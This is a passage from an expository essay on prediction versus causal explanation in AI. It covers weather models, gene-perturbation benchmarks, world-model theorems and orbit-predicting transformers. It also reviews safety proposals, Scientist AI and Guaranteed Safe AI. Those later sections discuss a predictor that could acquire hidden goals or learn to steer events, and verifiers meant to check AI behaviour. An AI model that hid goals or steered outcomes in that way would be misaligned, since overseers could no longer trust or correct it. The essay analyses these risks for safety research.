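Averaging explains why the earlier learned models forecast too few records, but it can't be the only reason for their larger errors. In the example, the typical (root mean square) error on days when the record fell would be lower for the average (5.6°C) than for the single simulation (6.7°C). To separate a forecast's information from its bias, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores each model by its potential accuracy, meaning how well it could do after an ideal statistical correction. On that measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. Its forecasts apparently contained signs of the coming records but understated them.

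### Storms stronger than any in training

A temperature that sets a record in one town may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data, which cover the whole world. Sun and colleagues designed a harder test by retraining FourCastNet, a learned model from Nvidia, without any data from times when a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above was active. They then used it to forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

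Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres. The retrained model's training data included no tropical storm below 988 hectopascals, and Category 5 storms in these data fall below 970. Its forecasts mostly went no lower than about 980. When a storm was stronger at the start of the forecast than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. A version trained with the same amount of data removed at random did fairly well, so the smaller dataset did not cause the problem. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual scores.

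The retrained model's data included many winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. These didn't help, presumably because heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air. But when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast some very strong storms there. It could apply what it learned from strong storms in one ocean to another, but couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

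Away from the ground, the inward pressure force in a real cyclone roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. In FourCastNet's forecasts, this balance failed within about 200 km of the centre, even when the model was trained on all the data. A physics-based model gets this balance from its equations.

Newer learned models predict cyclones much better than earlier ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. However, its peak winds were still too weak. Alet and colleagues largely fixed this by training WeatherNext Cyclones on records of nearly 5,000 observed storms as well as on global weather. Its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's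 ensemble. It also predicted wind speed better than HAFS, a specialised American physics-based model, even though HAFS has a much finer grid.

These results show that relevant examples can make up for missing physics. They leave Sun and colleagues' question open, because the new models had strong storms in their training data. A warming climate could produce storms stronger than any on record, and there are no examples of those to train on.

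### Which weather models explain

Researchers can use a physics-based model to answer what-if questions about the atmosphere. They can warm the sea or flatten a mountain range in the simulation, rerun it, and see what changes and how much each process contributed. The explanation comes from these experiments, since nobody could get it by reading the program. According to Kochkov and colleagues, one American model has 376,578 lines of code. GraphCast, a learned model, has only 5,417 lines, but reading them wouldn't explain its forecasts either, because what it has learned about weather is in its weights.

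People can experiment on a learned forecaster in the same way, by changing its input. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers added a tropical heat source to Pangu-Weather, a learned model, and its response agreed with theory. This is good evidence that such models do more than memorize past weather maps. But users had to know the theory already to check the response, and they couldn't trace how the network had produced it.

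NeuralGCM's equations calculate how moisture moves from place to place, and its neural network calculates what happens within each column of air, so researchers can separate water that arrived on the wind from water that the column gained or lost locally. However, they can't separate rain from evaporation in the version that Kochkov and colleagues tested, because the network outputs only the net change. To explain why a cloud formed, a meteorologist still has to interpret the network.

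NeuralGCM's results for a warmer world are mixed. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) report in the NeuralGCM preprint that the model behaved reasonably when they warmed the sea by one or two degrees but diverged from expectations at four. Only 22 of their 37 simulations of the past 40 years stayed stable to the end. Chen and colleagues tested a newer version with up to four degrees of warming and found that global temperature and rainfall responded much as in physics-based models, but the upper atmosphere responded differently. Nobody has observed a world four degrees warmer, so agreement with physics-based models is the best available check, but the models could share an error.

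According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025), NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases, and its users have to supply the sea temperatures. It therefore can't predict what would happen if people emitted more carbon dioxide unless another model first works out how much the sea would warm. Fully learned models are best at predicting weather over the next two weeks, but physics-based models explain it better. NeuralGCM comes closest to doing both, with clear explanations of large-scale motion but opaque ones for clouds.

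### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

A cell uses a gene by making RNA copies of it, and the number of copies is the gene's expression. With tools based on CRISPR, biologists can raise or lower the expression of a chosen gene and measure how thousands of others respond. Changing a gene's expression is an intervention in the causal sense, so predicting the result for a gene that nobody has changed yet directly tests whether a model captures causal relationships. Accurate predictions would also be useful, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs and laboratories can't test every combination.

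Several teams have trained large neural networks, called single-cell foundation models, on gene-expression data from millions of cells, hoping the networks would learn how genes depend on one another. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA, with much simpler methods that would be expected to perform worse.

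In the first test, experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in cancer cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave the models all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, and asked them to predict the other half. Their simple rival adds up the two separate effects:

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0.$$

Here $y_0$ is a gene's normal expression on a logarithmic scale, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its expression after changing gene A or gene B alone. If the normal level is 5, and changing A raises it to 6 while changing B lowers it to 4.5, the prediction for changing both is 5.5. All seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors than this sum, although they were also trained on data from 62 pairs and the sum used none.

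The sum does well because most effects add up. Only about 4% of the measured responses to pairs differed clearly from it. Biologists would most like to predict these interactions, but the sum can't predict any of them. The deep-learning models were no better at identifying them than a rule that always predicts normal expression, and they did especially badly on pairs whose joint effect was larger than the sum.

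In the second test, the models predicted the effects of changing single genes that had not been changed in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat either a small linear model or a baseline that predicted the average result of all the training changes for every gene. The most accurate method was a linear model pretrained on similar experiments in other cells. Pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little.

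This fits the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. But it isn't a clean test of the theorem, because the experimental datasets also resembled each other in other ways. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and some of the genetic changes may not have worked as intended.

### The dispute over metrics

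Other teams have found the same pattern. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report that another simple method outperforms leading deep-learning models. In *Systema*, simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT across ten datasets.

*Systema* also suggests a reason to distrust the usual scores. Changed cells may differ from normal ones in ways that depend little on which gene was changed. Suppose almost any change stresses a cell and raises a certain gene's expression by 1, but one particular change raises it by 1.2. A model that always predicts a rise of 1 will look accurate for that change, even though it uses no information about which gene was changed. An average captures only the shared response, so its good score may be due to an easy test rather than simple biology.

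Foundation models do better than simple methods on the measures used in some recent benchmarks. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that the question is still open and that people should choose a measure to suit the application. That seems right. A company looking for a drug target may only need to know which gene has the strongest effect on a disease, while someone worried about side effects needs to know how much everything else changes.

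Newer results haven't settled the question. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a simple method again matched or beat deep models, this time on four datasets and in the slightly different task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. The large perturbation model described in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* can also predict the effects of chemicals, which could make it more useful than a model limited to genes. Comparing it with a plain average would be a good test too.

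### Looking for the causal network

None of these predictors shows how genes act on one another. A gene regulatory network would, with an arrow from each gene to the genes it affects, and a biologist could use it to explain a result as well as predict it. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* includes a simple model of this type, which inferred a network from data and passed the effect of each change along the arrows. GEARS predicted better than this model, but the later studies found GEARS no better than an average. The network model was therefore probably a poor predictor, although the studies didn't all use the same measures.

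The network may have been wrong. *CausalBench* (2022) tested programs that try to discover such networks, using more than 400,000 measurements from experiments on genes. Nobody knows the full true network, so the benchmark checks whether the arrows a program draws correspond to strong effects in the experiments and whether the program misses real effects. Programs that made use of the data being experimental did no better than those that treated it as ordinary observation. Methods based on causal theory also failed to outperform other methods.

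This result is very different from the one Li and colleagues got with simulated data, where interventions helped a lot. It doesn't refute the theory behind these programs, because many of them assume that causes never form loops, while genes often regulate each other in loops. The measurements are also noisy, and RNA data leave out much of what matters in a cell, such as the activity of its proteins. Later programs may do better than those of 2022.

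No model in these comparisons both predicts and explains the effects of changing a gene. The additive rule is completely readable and hard to outperform, but it does not explain why a gene has its effect. A network could explain this if researchers could identify the right one.

The hybrid approach also has fewer known equations to build on in cell biology than in weather. NeuralGCM could keep $D(x)$ because physicists already knew the equations for moving air. Biologists know the chemistry of many individual reactions, but they have no comparable equations for how 20,000 genes affect one another. They have data from a growing number of experiments, which the most accurate method in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' second test reduced to ten unnamed dimensions.

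## Building AI systems around an explicit causal model

Neither GraphCast nor the most accurate predictor of gene changes comes with a list of causes. Perhaps nobody needs to supply one, because a good enough predictor or agent must already contain a causal model.

Researchers would call this a world model, though they use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it can mean a video generator or a learned simulator, and that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can count as containing a world model. Two theorems from Google DeepMind make the idea precise.

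### Coping with every change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes some facts, makes one decision and gets a score. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent has to decide well without retraining. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. They make three main assumptions:

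1. The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the score. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, but treating one does not.
2. Some changes to the environment change the best decision.
3. The agent copes with a very large set of interventions on every variable in the environment, such as fixing a variable or shifting it by a set amount, and with random mixtures of these.

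If the agent always decides optimally, one can infer from its decisions the full causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the score, including variables the agent can't observe. The only exceptions are environments so finely tuned that the probability of drawing one at random is zero.

The proof uses the mixture of interventions at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent gets a point for correctly guessing whether a patient will become seriously ill. We tell it that someone has made the patient's infection severe with probability $q$ and otherwise ensured that the patient stays well. If a severe infection leads to serious illness with probability $p$, the patient becomes ill with probability $qp$, so the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" at $qp=0.5$. If the agent switches at $q=0.625$, we can infer that $p=0.5/0.625=0.8$.

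We can repeat the test with a mild infection. If the agent now switches at $q=0.83$, the risk of serious illness is 60%, so the infection affects the illness. If the illness caused the infection instead, changing the infection would not change the risk of illness, and the agent would switch at the same value of $q$ in both tests.

If an agent makes small mistakes, we can recover its model only approximately. With a regret of up to 0.05 points, we can infer from a switch at $q=0.625$ only that $p$ is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that the recovered model may omit weak causal links.

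The third assumption is very demanding, because an agent that decides well under every intervention has already answered a huge number of causal questions. We should therefore expect it to have causal knowledge. More surprisingly, a single kind of decision is enough to reveal how all the variables behind it are connected.

Hospital records alone almost never determine a causal model, so the theorem implies that training on those records alone can't be relied on to produce an agent that copes with every change. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor, or a medical AI in the same position, would have to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

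Later work listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

### Reaching many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

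Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. We ask the robot to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals. A capable robot will choose "more than" if $k$ is 20 and "at most" if $k$ is 40. It will switch when $k$ is close to 30, so we can estimate the probability from its choices without seeing the door.

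With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error in the 30% probability is at most about 7 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit is 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events, which matters for safety because many disasters are rare.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

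The result doesn't apply to agents that only have to achieve a goal in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's policy, because the agent only has to pick the best action, and knowing which action is best doesn't tell us how likely it is to work.

The model in the 2025 theorem is also less causal than the one in the 2024 theorem. If two properties of the environment always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether one causes the other. It would need to know this only if someone intervened on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

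### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Neither theorem covers a system that only predicts well under familiar conditions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested such a system on the motion of planets. In the 17th century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted them very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

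$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum.

They then trained the transformer a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's quantities, a few examples should have been enough. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. A very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same examples.

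On a larger scale, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them resembled Newton's law. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)).$$

The test was arguably unfair, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so no network could work it out from the path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two observations from each test orbit in the further training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its implied law of gravity was wrong too.

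A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn only what their prediction task requires. The researchers took a network trained to predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A network doesn't need to tell such boards apart to predict moves.

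*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the transformer's data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and it couldn't have computed gravity without accurate distances.

Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary coordinates instead, using simpler data with one planet per sun. They also varied how many past positions the network could see, then measured how well a weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce various quantities:

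| Past positions | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse | $R^2$ for the force | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 | Lower |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 | Higher |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it. With only two, it has too little information to do this reliably. But if the steps are short, the next position is approximately

$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

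where $a$ is the planet's acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The two positions provide everything except the acceleration, which comes from the force, so the network has to compute the force.

This is a small example of the trade-off between prediction and explanation. The network that encoded the force, which explains the orbit, predicted less accurately than the one that fitted ellipses, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with the force would do better in situations unlike its training data. That would fit the invariance argument, but they didn't test their speculation.

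### Getting the model out

Even where the theorems apply, the model may be of little use to a reader. Richens and Everitt seem too optimistic when they suggest that we can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. Their procedure finds the links between variables that someone has already chosen and named, and it requires us to describe every intervention to the agent using those variables. They demonstrated it on simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

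The 2025 procedure produces a table of probabilities. For the test environment, which has 20 states and five actions, the table has 2,000 entries. An environment with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and its table would have about $10^{18}$ entries for each action. Such a table would be as unreadable as the weights of the network it came from. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not use it to plan.

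So there is still a case for building the causal model explicitly, and doing so needn't reduce accuracy. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned simulators with and without a causal graph, in settings where several agents interact. Both kinds did equally well under changed conditions when they had data on the whole scene, but when they had data on only part of it, the correct graph stopped errors from spreading between variables. However, learning causal structure from raw sensor readings proved practically intractable in the same study when the number of interventions was limited.

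### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed an AI system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. In their design, one part generates theories to explain the data and another uses the theories to answer questions. The answer averages over the theories, weighted by how probable each one is given the data:

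$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{data})=\sum_{T}P(T\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{answer}\mid T).$$

The two invented hospitals with identical records show why this could help. Without intensive care, 20% of asthmatics would die in one hospital and 7.4% in the other. A Scientist AI that gave both theories equal probability would estimate this risk at 13.7%. It could also show a doctor the two theories, which differ on whether intensive care works, so the doctor would know to investigate that question.

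There are far too many possible theories to sum over, so the design uses neural networks to approximate the sum. This brings back some of the opacity, because a person can read a theory but can't see why the network assigns it a high probability.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a more detailed version with three stages:

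1. A program rewrites the training data so that claims are separate from facts. "The drug works" becomes "this author wrote that the drug works", unless it is something like a direct measurement or a proof.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that any statement in ordinary language is true. A second network, the Explainer, can propose further statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor judges those too and averages over them.
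3. Ordinary code decides what to do with the answer. It withholds an answer, or blocks another AI system's action, if the Predictor's estimate of the resulting harm is too high.

This design models causes in two places. First, whenever the data contain a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible causes of someone making it. One fact can explain why many people reported the same thing, and the researchers assume that such causal explanations will usually come out as the most probable. Second, the Predictor treats releasing its answer as an intervention, so it can estimate the answer's effects.

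The result is less like a causal model than the 2025 description suggests. Its explanations are lists of statements with probabilities, and no graph or set of equations connects them all. The design also does not specify linked levels of detail, although statements in ordinary language can describe anything from a molecule to a hospital.

Training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The researchers argue that it would then have no reason to learn to steer events. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

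$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of possible Predictors with the same training loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. But nobody has measured either number. The paper argues that both should be small because the kinds of harm it covers require many coordinated errors. It excludes harm from honest mistakes and from misuse.

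By late 2026, most of the proposal had not been built. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. According to LawZero, Canada and Germany have since committed up to $300 million. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm, so we can't yet compare the accuracy of a Scientist AI with that of an ordinary language model.

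LawZero promises "fully interpretable and auditable predictions", but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the Predictor's network could contain beliefs that it can't express as statements, so its explanations might leave them out. They argue that a hidden goal would still be hard to sustain, because it would require a consistent pattern of errors that training penalises.

Critics also object that predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 5% chance, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Either forecast is correct once announced, so honesty doesn't determine which one to give, and the choice affects how likely the bank is to fail. Bengio and colleagues would leave that choice to the surrounding code, under rules that people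 can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes giving a set of forecasts instead of one.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds that a system that only answers questions is still a powerful resource for whoever has access to it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects economic pressure to favour autonomous agents even if safer designs are possible. In that case, Scientist AI could still serve as a check on those agents. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent verification, so that safety doesn't depend on the Predictor alone.

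### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that would check an AI system's behaviour against an explicit model of the world. They have three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines what must not happen. The verifier produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. This guarantee could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

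Suppose an AI system decides which pneumonia patients to send home, and the specification forbids sending home anyone with a risk of death above 15%. If the world model consists of the three equations for the first invented hospital, the verifier would calculate that the risk of death at home is 20% for asthmatics and 12% for everyone else, so it would reject any plan to send asthmatics home.

If we used the model of the second hospital by mistake, the risks would be 7.4% and 11.2%, and the verifier would approve sending everyone home. The proof would be valid, but asthmatics would die. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore recommends that the world model overestimate the possible effects where feasible. Here, we could keep both models and require every plan to be safe under each. This helps only if one of them is close to the truth.

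The world model doesn't have to describe everything. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people use the system. Multi-scale models would be useful because a verifier could work with a coarse model, as long as there was a known limit on its worst-case disagreement with a detailed one. If the coarse model gives a risk of 12% but could be wrong by up to five percentage points, the verifier can guarantee only that the risk is at most 17%, which is too high to pass the test.

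*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic one together, so that a verifier can work on the symbolic one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions causal models and simplified versions of physical laws as candidates for such models, but says that they "remain challenging to construct".

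Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the world model from a capable agent instead. This would save work, but the extracted model may contain the agent's mistakes. As the 1% example showed, it could also be very inaccurate about rare events, which a safety check has to predict correctly.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million British government programme to put these ideas into practice. ARIA originally wanted to use AI in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In late 2025 it moved away from its plan to develop specialised AI systems for this, and later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications. Since May 2026, the programme has focused on tools that help AI agents write mathematical proofs about software and other systems, mainly for cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software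 and hardware are secure.

ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, which had disproved its assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. The new focus also avoids the hardest part of the original idea, which is modeling real-world systems. A verifier can work from a program's code, which largely determines what the program does, but a hospital has no equivalent. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence about whether people can build reliable causal models of medicine or the economy.

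One team in the programme has done work of that kind, interviewing more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and building mathematical models of how those chains operate. As with the manhole records in New York, much of the work was learning from people who knew the domain.

### Models written as programs

Language models may be able to take over some of this work by writing the world model as a program. People can read a program, run it with changed inputs and correct a single line, as they can with the equations of a structural causal model.

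In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) did this for the way humans, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards. In the experiments they modelled, a subject repeatedly chooses between options and finds out whether each choice pays off. A classic model keeps a value $V$ for each option and updates it after every reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha(r-V).$$

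If $V$ is 0.5, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the subject gets a reward of 1, the value rises to 0.6. The researchers had a language model write many programs of this kind. They fitted each program's parameters to the data, scored the program by how well it predicted choices, and gave the best programs back to the language model to improve.

For all three species, the resulting programs predicted choices better than scientists' best hand-written models. They are also readable enough to suggest hypotheses about how the subjects learn. However, a hand-written model is easier to beat than a large neural network trained on the same choices, so this comparison doesn't show that readable programs can match the best opaque predictors. A program that predicts choices well may also describe a different process from the one in the animal's brain, just as an ellipse can predict an orbit without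 representing gravity. And a search that rewards only prediction does nothing to keep its programs short.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a game's rules and some sample games, and had it write a program that lists the legal moves and computes the result of each. A standard search method used the program to plan ahead. In nine of ten games, this system played at least as well as a leading language model that chose its moves directly. Four of the games were new, so the language model could not have memorised them.

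This is a good result for explicit models, but games suit the method unusually well because they have complete written rules. The result also measures how well the system played rather than how accurately it predicted.

*The Singapore Consensus* describes a similar limit for a related idea, turning part of what a network has learned into verified code. A physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but can't do the same for how they recognise their mother's face. A hospital's rules for allocating beds are probably more like steering a rocket, while reading a chest X-ray is more like recognising a face. A program that models the hospital could therefore show how asthma, intensive care and survival are connected, but it might still need an opaque network to read the X-rays.
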